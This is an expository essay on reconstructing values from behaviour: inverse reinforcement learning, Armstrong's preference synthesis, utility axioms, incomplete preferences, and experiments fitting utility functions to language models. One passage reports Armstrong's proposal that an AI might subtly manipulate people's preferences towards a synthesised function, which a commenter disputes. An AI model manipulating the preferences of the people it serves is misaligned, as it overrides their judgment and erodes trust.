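Ruthenis tentatively counts a habit of folding blankets as a rudimentary value. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the habit could belong to the reward, because the person likes folded blankets, or to the reward-to-policy map, because she likes a tidy room and has learned to get one by folding blankets. It could also be a quirk of the map that serves no goal. A planner maximizing her reward would keep folding blankets in the first case but might buy a duvet in the second. The policy can't settle which explanation is right, because it doesn't determine how to divide the behaviour between the reward and the map.

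Ruthenis's procedure tends to classify skills as values with small weights. Choosing to classify biases this way is riskier. Someone who pays more for chocolate after seeing a large number could have an anchoring bias, or she could value chocolate more after seeing large numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI manipulates or overrides a person's preferences when it pushes her towards situations where her policy serves her own reward very badly. If the chocolate buyer's anchoring counts as part of her reward, a shop assistant who shows her large numbers is satisfying her preferences rather than manipulating them.

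### Means and ends

A similar difficulty arises between one value and another. In de Font-Reaulx (2025), *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, a woman called Miriam gets a flu vaccination. An algorithm that sees this may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. In fact she values it only because she doesn't want the flu. The paper gives the value of an outcome *o* as its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

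V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

The impact of *o* on an outcome *x* is the expected value of *x* or its absence if *o* occurs, minus that expected value if *o* doesn't occur. Suppose Miriam assigns the flu a value of −100 and its absence a value of 0, and believes that vaccination cuts her risk from 40 to 10 per cent. If vaccination has no intrinsic value to her, its total value is −10 − (−40) = 30. She would make the same choice if she gave vaccination an intrinsic value of 30 and didn't mind the flu. In a year without flu, vaccination would be worth nothing under the first set of values but still 30 under the second.

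De Font-Reaulx, a philosopher, objects to representing values with a simple utility function, because it can show that Miriam values both vaccination and freedom from flu but not that she values vaccination because it protects her from flu. The objection applies to a function that gives each intermediate state its total value, V. If the function scores only the ends, r, a planner can work out the value of vaccination from its world model and revise it when the flu disappears. It is therefore better to store r than V, but this again requires telling them apart.

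Much of what people value never shows in their behaviour, because the occasion never arises. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, since scorpions threaten health and the cousin presumably values health. An AI that could infer values from other values in this way could predict people's attitudes to new technologies or unprecedented disasters. For this to work, the AI would need to know people's beliefs and more basic values, and people would have to value things roughly in proportion to how well they serve those basic values.

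This last condition is doubtful for an agent made of heuristics, because training can strengthen a habit that serves some end even if the agent never values the habit as a means to that end. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do when the link rests on an error, as when someone smokes because he wrongly believes smoking barely affects his health.

### What stronger assumptions can identify

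An observer who assumes that the agent is rational in a specified way can sometimes identify a unique answer. Some results of this kind apply to agents that value randomness in their choices as well as reward. Yao and colleagues report from earlier work that if two such agents share a reward but have different discount factors, both known to the observer, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. Potential shaping gives an idea of why. The 9 and the 10 in the corridor cancel for a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 but not for one with 0.5, so watching both robots can show whether the reward includes them.

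The observer usually doesn't know the discount factors. Yao and colleagues show that if the observer gets them wrong, either no reward fits both agents or a single reward does, up to a constant, and it may be the wrong one. In their experiments with more than two experts, a reward fitted the data only for a small set of discount factors, so the observer could often infer the factors too. Using this method on the schoolteacher would require several people who shared her values exactly but differed in patience.

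*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies attitudes to risk. It assumes that the observer already knows the reward, such as an amount of money, and wants to learn a utility function over the total reward. Someone with no money might choose a certain €50 over a gamble between €150 and nothing, but take the gamble once she has €1,000. The researchers asked 15 people from their own lab what they would do in a small five-step problem, and 10 gave answers that depended on how much they had already earned. Standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning don't allow for this dependence.

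Observing the agent in one environment isn't enough here either. Suppose totals run from 0 to 2, with U(0) = 0 and U(2) = 2, and the agent prefers a certain 1 to an even chance of 0 or 2. This shows only that U(1) is at least 1. If the chance of getting 2 rises to 75 per cent, an agent with U(1) = 1.1 gambles and an agent with U(1) = 1.9 doesn't, so the observer can't predict what this agent will do.

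She can raise the chance until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at 80 per cent, U(1) must be 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Lazzati and Metelli prove more generally that exactly one utility function fits if there are at least three states, two actions and two time steps, and the observer has all the deterministic optimal policies for every possible transition function and reward. But no one can observe an agent in every possible environment, and the proof also requires the agent to be optimal in all of them. The result also identifies only the agent's attitude to risk, because the reward is already given. Lazzati and Metelli describe learning the reward and the attitude to risk together as the most interesting and challenging version of the problem, and leave it for later work.

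Such proofs don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because they fix the reward-to-policy map in advance. If the real agent has a different map, the method may return a precise but wrong answer. One could instead try to change the person to fit the assumption. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people can be influenced to express preferences in a way that better fits a chosen model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs.) This might make the inference more accurate, but someone trying to discover her own values would need to know whether the influence changed those values or only how she expressed them.

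### Building a function instead of finding one

In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong responded to his own theorem by stating the normative assumptions openly and using them to build a utility function from what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference exists in a person's mental model of some situation and compares two possibilities that differ in one respect, as in "I wish I were rich rather than poor". Each has a weight that measures its intensity. Armstrong chooses to count these internal comparisons as the person's preferences, and acknowledges that this choice does not follow from the facts.

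At any moment a person has only a few such comparisons in mind, so the procedure uses short hypothetical questions to elicit more. Armstrong keeps them short because a long scenario can create the preference it was meant to measure. The procedure then groups similar answers, extends each group to cover every possible world, and combines the groups in a weighted sum. Preferences about extreme situations get less weight. Meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, raise or lower the weights of the others. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, by a sympathetic reader, describes the process as starting at the highest level of meta-preference and working down, updating the procedure at each level.

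Armstrong doesn't think human preferences resemble a utility function. He wants one as the end product because he expects it to be more stable than other kinds of goal when an agent can modify itself, and easier to transfer between agents or situations.

### A robot with contradictory preferences

*Full toy model for preference learning* works through the procedure for an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes, called rubes, and blue eggs, called bleggs. They arrive on a conveyor belt and the robot can put them in bins. Sloppy training has left it with these comparisons:

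| Preference | Weight for rubes | Weight for bleggs |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over conveyor belt | 2 | none |

It also dislikes any object moving one step to the right on the belt, with weight 1. The weights are inconsistent because, for a rube, comparing the correct bin with the floor and the floor with the wrong bin gives a total of 24, but comparing the two bins directly gives 20.

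The procedure looks for utilities that come as close as possible to all the comparisons. According to *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, a weight does two jobs: it sets how far apart two outcomes should be, and how much it matters to get that distance right. Let the floor be worth 0, the right bin *u* and the wrong bin −*u*. For rubes the quantity to minimise is then

20(2u − 20)² + 12(u − 12)² + 12(u − 12)²

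The minimum is at u = 10.46, between the 10 that the direct comparison implies and the 12 that the others imply. The same calculation for bleggs gives 8.60. If all three comparisons counted equally, the result for rubes would be 10.67, so the choice of weighting makes little difference here. Armstrong hopes that the many other choices in the procedure will also matter little, or at least that none of them will lead to disaster.

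The robot has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg elsewhere, so nothing connects the two sets of outcomes. The procedure therefore gives each set an average value of zero. A blegg at the left end of the belt then gets a value of +2, although the robot's only preference about belts is that moving along them is bad. On a longer belt the value would be higher. In the discussion under *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, adding trivial copies of some worlds similarly reverses the ranking of two others. In both cases the result depends on how finely someone has divided up the possibilities, and Aronowitz thinks part of a person's values may lie in that division.

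The robot has two meta-preferences. The first, with weight 1, is that its preferences about rubes and bleggs should mirror each other. This lowers each rube weight for the bins by 1 and raises each blegg weight by 1, and recalculating gives about 9.84 and 9.22. The second, with weight 2, is that only preferences involving bins should matter. The two preferences about the belt have weights of 2 and 1, so the second meta-preference removes them, along with the odd +2.

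Removing the belt preferences simplifies the utility function, but it also removes the robot's only reason for caution when strange objects start to arrive, some alive, some floating, none much like a rube or a blegg. The robot can press a button that stops them from coming. If its utility function covers only the bins, the button has no value, because the robot can ignore the objects without losing utility. If the function still includes the belt preferences, the robot loses 4.44 units of utility when a rube leaves the room on the belt and 2 when a blegg does. A cautious robot facing an object that might count as half of each would then value the button at up to 3.22.

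The timing of the questions matters too. Armstrong adds a second robot that does the same job. If asked at the start, the first robot answers that it cares equally about its own sorting and the other's. If asked halfway through, it answers that it cares only about its own until it has caught up, and about both equally after that. The two sets of answers give different utility functions, and the designer has to choose between them unless the robot has a meta-preference about which to use.

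### Objections to the construction

Armstrong says that his procedure constructs a utility function rather than discovering one. He thinks it would be dangerous to assume that there is a true function to find when no theory provides an effective way to find it. A commenter infers that once the procedure and the model of the person are fixed, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. Armstrong prefers to say that people have no consistent preferences, and that the function approximates the inconsistent ones they do have. He still wants to be able to call a result bad, so he proposes a few broad checks from outside the procedure, including having people inspect the result.

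Another commenter doubts the step that extends a partial preference to every possible world. The commenter values positive conscious experience but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having any. Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should be able to extend the preference. In reply, he agrees that it can't yet and moves the problem to an earlier stage, where the procedure works out what a person's concepts refer to. The difficulty is the same at either stage. The robot faces a mild version of this problem when a purple cube arrives. It could ignore the cube, treat it as partly a rube, or use a spare bin for purple things, and its preferences about red cubes don't determine which.

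The weights may also be unreliable. A reader of the toy model points out that when values differ by several orders of magnitude, people answering surveys struggle to use a consistent scale and don't notice the inconsistency. A utility function based on uncorrected answers will include this error. Correcting it requires a model of how people's answers go wrong, and therefore another judgement about what in the answers is bias and what is value.

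Armstrong argues that even a rough version of the utility function would avoid the worst outcomes. If people can see that a world without human contact violates most of their preferences, a very intelligent AI could too. A commenter objects that the function is synthesised before the AI receives it, so the AI's intelligence can't be a reason to trust the synthesis. Armstrong answers that the AI would be approximating an ideal version of the synthesis procedure, and wouldn't make mistakes that people could easily spot. This assumes that the ideal version captures what people care about, which he says needs more research.

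Armstrong also expects people who hear a machine announce their true preferences to answer that no machine will tell them what they want. He suggests involving them in constructing the utility function and, if the function seems safe, perhaps having the AI subtly manipulate their preferences towards it. A commenter asks why the AI shouldn't let people change the function instead, since they would trust the AI less if they discovered the manipulation.

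One otherwise impressed reader isn't convinced that the end product should be a utility function. Some of what people want from an AI concerns how it makes decisions, such as whether it accepts correction. To express this as a score for states of the world, a designer has to translate from decisions to states and back, and each translation can introduce errors.

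## Which preferences a utility function can represent

A utility function can represent an agent's preferences only if those preferences are consistent with one another. The schoolteacher might recover the goal behind each of her habits and still find that no utility function matches her choices.

### The axioms

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what fitting together requires. Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery leads to one of several outcomes with known probabilities, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with a single result. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the four axioms that the preferences must satisfy. For the teacher they come to this:

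| Axiom | What it requires of her |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If she likes group work at least as much as a lecture, and a lecture at least as much as a worksheet, she likes group work at least as much as a worksheet |
| Independence | If she prefers group work to a lecture, she also prefers a coin toss between group work and a fire drill to a coin toss between a lecture and a fire drill |
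| Continuity | If she prefers a lively lesson to a lecture, and a lecture to chaos, she would accept some small enough risk of chaos to get the lively lesson, and refuse some large enough risk |

An agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

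Preferences between lotteries also determine the spacing of the numbers. The teacher gave 7 to a lesson in which everyone takes part, 4 to a lecture and 0 to a lesson that falls apart. These numbers imply that she is indifferent between the lecture and group work when group work has a 4/7 (about 57 per cent) chance of succeeding. If she is actually indifferent at 80 per cent, the lecture should get 0.8 × 7 = 5.6. She can choose the zero and the unit freely, and her preferences determine everything else.

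Some human values break these axioms. Suppose the teacher would not accept any risk of humiliating a pupil, however small, to make an ordinary lesson livelier. Her preference violates continuity. If a utility function gives humiliation any finite value, the livelier lesson will outweigh a small enough risk of it, and a planner using that function would take the risk.

Her habits also don't determine whether she should be indifferent between a lecture and group work at 57 per cent or at 80 per cent, so she would have to form most of her preferences about lotteries before the theorem could turn them into numbers.

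### Habits that form a cycle

Three reasonable habits can together make preferences intransitive. Suppose the teacher compares lesson plans two at a time. One habit favours participation, one favours covering the syllabus and one favours calm. Each applies only when the two plans differ by at least two points on what it favours.

| Plan | Participation | Syllabus | Calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: group work | 3 | 2 | 1 |
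| B: lecture | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C: worksheet | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Group work and a lecture differ by two points only on participation, so she chooses group work. A lecture and a worksheet differ by two points only on the syllabus, so she chooses the lecture. A worksheet and group work differ by two points only on calm, so she chooses the worksheet. To represent these choices, a utility function would need U(group work) > U(lecture) > U(worksheet) > U(group work), which is impossible because U(group work) would have to be greater than itself.

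Each habit has a clear goal, and each goal on its own ranks the three plans consistently. If her planner recovered the goals and added the scores, every plan would get 6 and she would be indifferent between them. Other weights would break the tie, but any weighted sum produces a transitive ranking, which must conflict with at least one of her three choices. Ruthenis's procedure would therefore give her a utility function only by overriding a habit.

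The usual argument that such cycles are irrational is the money pump. Suppose the teacher has a worksheet. A colleague offers to swap it for his lecture notes if she adds €1, and she accepts because she prefers the lecture. She then pays him another €1 to swap the notes for his group-work materials, and a third €1 to swap those materials for the worksheet. She ends up with the worksheet she started with and has lost €3.

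She could avoid this version of the money pump by looking ahead. If she knows that exactly these three offers are coming, she can foresee that taking the group-work materials will lead her back to the worksheet. She prefers the lecture to the worksheet, so she stops after the first trade. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) therefore uses a stricter definition, in which the agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it faced.

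A different set of offers does this. On Thursday the colleague offers the group-work materials for €1. If she declines, she can have the lecture notes for free on Friday. If she declines those too, she can choose on Sunday between the worksheet and the group-work materials, both free. She knows that on Sunday she would take the worksheet, so on Friday she would take the lecture notes. On Thursday she is therefore choosing between group work for €1 and a lecture, and she pays for the group work. The same materials would be free on Sunday, but she knows she wouldn't choose them then. If she could commit on Thursday to a choice for Sunday, she could avoid paying even though her preferences would still be cyclic.

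### A utility function for any behaviour

The cycle produces a contradiction only if a worksheet counts as the same outcome regardless of which plan the teacher rejected for it. She could say that "a worksheet instead of group work" and "a worksheet instead of a lecture" are different outcomes. Each of the three pairs of plans then gives two outcomes, for six in total. She can assign a utility of 1 to the three she chooses and 0 to the three she rejects without contradiction.

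Sometimes this is a fair description. If the teacher had promised the class group work, handing out a worksheet would be different from handing one out on an ordinary day. But the axioms don't limit how much an outcome may include, so it could include everything that has ever happened. Any agent then has a utility function that gives 1 to the history it actually produces and 0 to every other history, which makes losing €3 part of the best possible history for the teacher who lost it.

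Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, argues against the idea that coherent agents must pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument from the premises that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. The comment accepts the argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah's conclusion.

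This utility function doesn't help someone reconstruct values, because a planner can't use it. Suppose a visiting author offers to talk to the teacher's class on Monday. The history the teacher actually produced has no author in it, so the function gives 0 to every history that does, and her planner has no basis for choosing among them. She could instead list the right action for every possible situation and give 1 to any history that follows the list. That function would cover the author's visit, but she would need to know her whole policy to write it, and the function would only restate that policy.

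In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that an observer who puts no limit on the form of a person's utility function can't rule out one that assigns 1 to exactly what the person did. They add that utility functions are useful in practice because people design them to be compact.

The description of an outcome therefore has to omit most details so that new situations can share features with old ones, but the axioms don't determine which details to omit. Omitting too many brings back the cycle and can also discard something the agent cares about, as Aronowitz warned about categories.

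### Gaps in preference

Completeness is perhaps the axiom that people's values violate most often. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who invented it, remarked that it may be more realistic to allow for someone who can say neither which of two options she prefers nor that they are equally desirable. The economists Karni and Vierø begin a paper on incomplete preferences with this remark.

This condition, a preferential gap, is easy to confuse with indifference, because the agent has no strict preference in either case. Thornley distinguishes them by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. But someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be undecided when the egg comes with a dollar. If so, she has a preferential gap, even if she would pick one when forced,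 because she may pick arbitrarily.

A set of utility functions can represent a gap in an agent's preferences. On this approach, the agent prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Suppose the teacher counts each silent pupil as a loss of 1. She is sure that an untaught topic is worse than four silent pupils and not as bad as ten, but has no view on how it compares with the numbers in between.

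| Lesson | If an untaught topic costs 4 | If an untaught topic costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Group work: one topic untaught, nobody silent | −4 | −10 |
| Lecture: every topic taught, six pupils silent | −6 | −6 |
| Better lecture: five pupils silent | −5 | −5 |
| Much better lecture: three pupils silent | −3 | −3 |

The functions rank group work and the lecture differently, so she has no preference between them. The rankings still differ if one more pupil speaks in the lecture. If only three pupils are silent in the lecture, both functions rank it higher, and she prefers it. If she had a single function that subtracted 6 for an untaught topic, she would be indifferent between group work and the first lecture, and one more speaking pupil would be enough to give her a preference.

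A set like this can also describe a researcher's uncertainty about the teacher's exact weight. More evidence would narrow the researcher's set, but a gap in the teacher's own preferences would remain however well anyone understood her. Someone who treats that gap as missing information may keep asking questions until the teacher invents an answer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that many gaps in people's preferences come from values that have no common scale. Their example is a person who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function can at best approximate what people want. Like de Font-Reaulx, they object that such a function leaves out the reasons for a person's preferences,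 which makes it a poor guide to what she would want in an unfamiliar case.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model decisions in three stages. First, several procedures evaluate the options, each applying one concept such as helpfulness or beauty. A second step compares the results where the person is willing to trade them off and leaves the rest unranked. The person then decides. Ruthenis's planner similarly keeps separate goals as separate terms, but it requires a weight for each. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the weights may depend on the context or may not exist.

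Leaving options unranked makes planning harder. The teacher's planner could discard any lesson that every function in her set scores below some other available lesson, but it would still need another rule to choose among the rest.

### Whether incomplete preferences can survive

Many writers on AI safety expected advanced agents to lose the gaps in their preferences. They cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some way the agent cares about and no worse in any other.

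Thornley checked the theorems and argues that none of them shows that an agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent can accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain its degrees of belief, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

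The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for completeness. The agent has a gap between A and B and another between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A, so it might swap A for B and then B for A−. For the teacher, A would be group work, B the lecture with six silent pupils, and A− group work in which one pupil stays silent. If she made both swaps, she would end up with a worse version of the lesson she started with.

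But her preferences never force her to make both swaps. She can follow Thornley's rule of never choosing anything strictly worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has turned down group work, she keeps the lecture rather than swapping it for A−. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer A− to the lecture. Thornley shows that the rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness without ever making it act against a preference. This result assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and that it knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards from them. He adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with gaps in its preferences either.

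A commenter under *There are no coherence theorems* finds completeness quite reasonable and asks for a concrete example of a highly intelligent and economically useful system whose preferences are incomplete. Chess engines are a weak example because the gaps in their preferences never affect what they do. They play far better than any human and have no preferences about anything outside the game, but they can rank every move they will ever have to choose from.

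Another reply accepts the rule but doubts that the agent still has gaps in any sense that matters. After the teacher swaps group work for the lecture and refuses to swap again, an observer could describe her as valuing the lecture at least as highly as group work. As she turns down more options, her choices may increasingly resemble those of someone with complete preferences. Which complete preferences they resemble would depend on the order of the offers, so whoever controls that order could influence what she seems to want.

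I agree with Thornley's main point that an agent doesn't need complete preferences to avoid losses. But his rule requires the agent to remember which options it has turned down, and a heuristic that responds only to its current options can't do that.

### Adding up reward over time

Even complete and transitive preferences may not suit a planner from reinforcement learning. Such planners usually work with a reward for each step that depends only on the present state and action, known as a Markov reward. The utility of a whole history is then the discounted sum

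U = R(s₁, a₁) + γR(s₂, a₂) + γ²R(s₃, a₃) + …

This form restricts which preferences the agent can have. If the teacher puts the same first step before two possible futures, the reward for that step is added to both, and the difference in value between them is multiplied by γ, so the step can never reverse which future is better.

In 2023, Michael Bowling and colleagues studied the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward. They found that it requires an axiom about time beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. David Abel and colleagues had already proved in 2021 that no Markov reward can express certain tasks.

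Keeping a promise is a simple example. On Monday the teacher promises her class either group work or a worksheet for Tuesday, and on Tuesday she gives them one or the other. She only wants to keep her word. Suppose that the state on Tuesday describes the classroom but not what she promised. If she promised group work, keeping her word is the better history only if

R(classroom, group work) > R(classroom, worksheet)

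because Monday's reward is the same either way. If she promised a worksheet, the inequality must go the other way. No reward can satisfy both, although a utility function over whole histories can easily give 1 to a kept promise and 0 to a broken one.

The designer can fix this by adding the promise to the state. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that, in general, each state must include everything relevant from the past, and that this takes careful engineering. The designer has to know which parts of the past matter before the reward can depend on them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest more structured formats, such as temporal logics, which can state conditions like "if she promised it, she eventually does it", and reward machines, which track progress through a task.

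### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, so they can test directly whether its choices fit a utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a kayak, the model receiving $500,000, global poverty falling by 10 per cent, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They gave pairs of these descriptions to 23 models, asked which state each model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

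The 500 outcomes form almost 125,000 pairs, so an algorithm chose which to ask about, favouring pairs that looked close or contained outcomes it had rarely used. The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

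The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. Cycles became rarer as models grew, falling below 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models, whereas choosing at random between each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. The utilities of lotteries also came closer to the expected utilities of their outcomes in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

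Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting on seven newer models with four narrower sets of outcomes (religions, animal species, countries and policies). The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and set. The basic result, that one ranking accounts for most of a model's choices in this format, therefore seems solid.

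The answer format guarantees part of this fit. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model restricted to a single-token answer picks the token by the same rule as a standard economic model of choice with random utility. The paper can therefore treat the model's internal scores for "A" and "B" as utilities for that question. The format does not guarantee that an outcome keeps the same score when the alternative, the order or the wording changes, so this has to be tested. The paper finds a clear difference between coherence about economic content and insensitivity to features that should be irrelevant.

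### Order, wording and noise

The order of the options affects even capable models' answers when they have no strong preference. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answers "A" whichever option comes first, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as expressing indifference. In either order, it chooses the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000. Averaging over both orders counts "always A" as a 50 per cent preference for each option, which makes the utilities fit markedly better.

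The answers could equally well come from a preferential gap. If GPT-4o were indifferent at exactly $3,000, $3,100 should be enough to make it take the money. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, Thornley's test would count this as a gap. The three amounts leave a wide range untested, and a gap and indifference look the same in the averaged data. The evidence that larger models have more complete preferences is also weaker than it sounds. It comes from measuring how decisively models chose, but an agent can be indifferent between many options and still have complete preferences, or choose decisively between options it can't compare.

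Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to the questions affected the utilities. They translated the questions into other languages, rephrased them, altered punctuation and labels, and placed them after long software engineering logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated across these changes.

A change that makes the stakes clearer has a larger effect. The most widely reported result of *Utility Engineering* was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers calculated this from choices between statements about how many people are saved from a terminal illness. One reader reran the experiment with the original wording and got a ratio of about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life. When the reader added to each option that the people in the other option die, the ratio fell to about 1.7. The reader suspected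 that models had taken the original question to be about which news they would rather hear. Mazeika replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities needn't match, but agreed that the models don't have a single utility function. Utilities from two wordings can remain highly correlated even when such ratios change, but a planner that trades goals off against each other depends on the ratios.

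Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raise a related doubt about surveys that measure which culture's values a model shares. They tested whether the results reflect the model or the survey's design, and whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. They found significant limitations.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether the remaining inconsistency is noise. They asked seven open-weight models to choose between every pair of items from lists of 50, using four wordings and presenting each pair in both orders. For one list, the models had to decide which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred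 to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

If a model's choices came from a single ranking with equal noise on every item, they would obey strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model that chooses *x* over *y* 80 per cent of the time and *y* over *z* 70 per cent of the time should choose *x* over *z* at least 80 per cent of the time. In nearly every test, the models broke this rule more than such noise could explain, and still did so when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

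This doesn't quite refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which allows a different amount of noise for each outcome. Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* have mean utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and the utility of *z* is much noisier than the others. The model could then choose *x* over *y* 98 per cent of the time but *x* over *z* only 69 per cent of the time, which breaks the rule even though the model has a single ranking. It could not produce the cycle with the athlete, the executive and the old woman, because it is always more likely to choose the outcome with the higher mean. However, Chawla and colleagues tested fairly small language models, so cycles may still become rarer with scale.

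Their explanation is that a model may contain several consistent rankings and use one or another each time it answers. Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that voters with consistent rankings can produce a cycle as a group, and the same could happen when one model's answers are pooled. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. On the runaway-car questions, the estimated number of rankings was about 1 for Gemma 4 31B, 2.6 for human respondents and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The highest estimates are less certain because the method became less reliable on artificial data with five rankings.

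These rankings probably aren't all sets of values. The researchers also asked which of two US cities has more people, and it took 4.9 rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers there too. That question is factual, so those rankings presumably don't reflect different values. But if a model does switch between sets of values, fitting one utility function to all its answers could give a planner a compromise that the model never uses.

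Fitting a utility function also gets harder when a model describes someone else's preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines systems that turn a person's description of what she wants into numbers for an algorithm. It finds that no single stable utility function, measured in dollars, can reproduce a model's average numerical judgments. Under such a function, if a hotel room with a view is worth $30 more to her than one without, and the room without a view is worth $20 more than one by the lift, the room with a view must be worth $50 more than the one by the lift. A teacher who asked a language model to compile her values would need to check whether its numbers add up in this way.

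### Whether the utilities motivate the model

A good fit doesn't show that the model uses a utility function to choose. Mazeika and colleagues found that simple probes, trained on a model's internal activity, could predict the fitted utilities, and more accurately in larger models. This is evidence that the information is present, but information can be present without being used. The corridor robot's memory cell, for example, contained its goal before anything in the robot used it.

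Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the utilities affect how well a model performs. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund an outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Judges who couldn't see the promise compared the two entries.

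Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, because their entries won 76.8 per cent of the time when the researchers urged them to make an effort. Entries got worse when the prize would fund something harmful, and won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor. So the models responded to what the prize would fund, but apparently not in proportion to their fitted utilities.

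The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or may have treated good work as the right response whatever the prize. Zhou and Ackerman also mention earlier research in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their performance. The fitted utilities may therefore predict what a model will recommend better than how hard it will work for it.

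## Experiments on whether people and language models can report what they value

Zhou and Ackerman tested utilities that researchers had fitted to the models' answers. An agent that reconstructs its own values could also try to state them directly. If asked how much more she cares about participation than about the syllabus, the schoolteacher would probably have an answer. Researchers can check such answers when they have another measure of what drove the agent's choices.

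### Reasons that people invent for their habits

People who act without a reason often work out afterwards which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, and then adopt them. Psychologists call this rationalization and mostly treat it as a failing, but Fiery Cushman defends it in *Rationalization is rational* (2020). Instincts, habits and social norms contain useful information that a person's reasoning may lack, and he thinks rationalization is a way to extract it.

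For example, an infant who crawls to a high edge pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If she then concludes that they are, she credits herself with a belief she didn't have, but the belief is true. In Fiji, a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafoods, most of which are toxic. Most mothers obey simply because it is the norm. A mother who explains her obedience by deciding that these seafoods are dangerous can then conclude that she shouldn't feed them to her baby or to a sick relative.

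Cushman calls such an explanation a useful fiction. On Cushman's account, the mother had no hidden reason to discover, so she constructs one, which is useful if it serves her well afterwards. Ruthenis's planner, by contrast, tries to discover a heuristic's purpose. If the schoolteacher's habit had no goal behind it, she could still decide that she asks easy questions to get pupils to join in, and from then on she would have that goal.

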